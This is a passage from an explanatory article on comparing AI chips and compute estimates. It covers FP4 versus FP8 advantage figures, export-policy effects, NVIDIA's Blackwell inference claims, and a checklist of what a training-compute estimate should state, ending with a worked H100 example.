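Readers can use this share to recalculate the advantage with other weights for FP4. For training on a B300, moving from FP8 to FP4 gives a factor of 1.3 after correcting for accuracy, so the advantage is 21 × (⅓ + ⅔ × 1.3) ≈ 26. With TPP's weights, the factor is 1.5 and the advantage is 28. The figure of 49 is appropriate only for work that runs well in FP4 and whose speed is limited by arithmetic, such as processing long inputs with a model tested in FP4.

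The Institute for Progress preferred FP8 for its main comparisons because no frontier lab was known to have trained a large model in FP4. NVIDIA has since trained one, Nemotron 3 Ultra, mostly in FP4, so the case for the lower figure is now somewhat weaker. But for training, correcting for accuracy still keeps the result much closer to 21 than to 49.

Export policy affects the estimate far more than the number format does. With unlimited sales of the H200, the Institute for Progress expected the advantage to shrink to 1.3–4.0 times in FP8, or 2.1–6.7 times in FP4. (Its summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.) The January rule caps shipments, which makes sales on that scale less likely.

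The same analysis rejects NVIDIA's claim that Blackwell is 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. It finds the two nearly equal per dollar for many kinds of inference, and Blackwell up to 5 times ahead for the work that suits it best. For agents, Blackwell is probably ahead per dollar, because the GB300's 20-fold lead over the H100's generation far exceeds any plausible difference in price. Comparing national computing power by peak arithmetic, in either format, probably understates the US advantage in running agents.

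### What an estimate should state

Readers can convert an estimate to another unit only if its author gives the inputs. For training compute, these are:

- the number and exact version of the chips, and how long they ran
- the number format of the matrix products in each phase of training
- the peak per chip, and whether it is dense
- the utilization, and the peak it refers to
- whether the total includes attention, recomputation and generated data
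- the exchange rate, if the author has weighted operations by format

Anyone citing a growth rate should state the years it covers, the chips in the sample, how the calculation treated tensor cores, and whether the rate is per chip, per dollar or per watt. Anyone citing a legal threshold should name the rule and its date, and give the number format used to calculate total processing performance (TPP).

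One sentence could state all of this for the example above, such as "The estimate is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from 3,000 H100 SXM GPUs running for 90 days at an MFU of 40%, relative to a dense BF16 tensor peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, with no generated data." A reader can work out that the same GPUs would need about 98 days to reach the EU threshold. Their combined TPP is 3,000 × 15,832 = 47.5 million, about four times the limit in the November rule.
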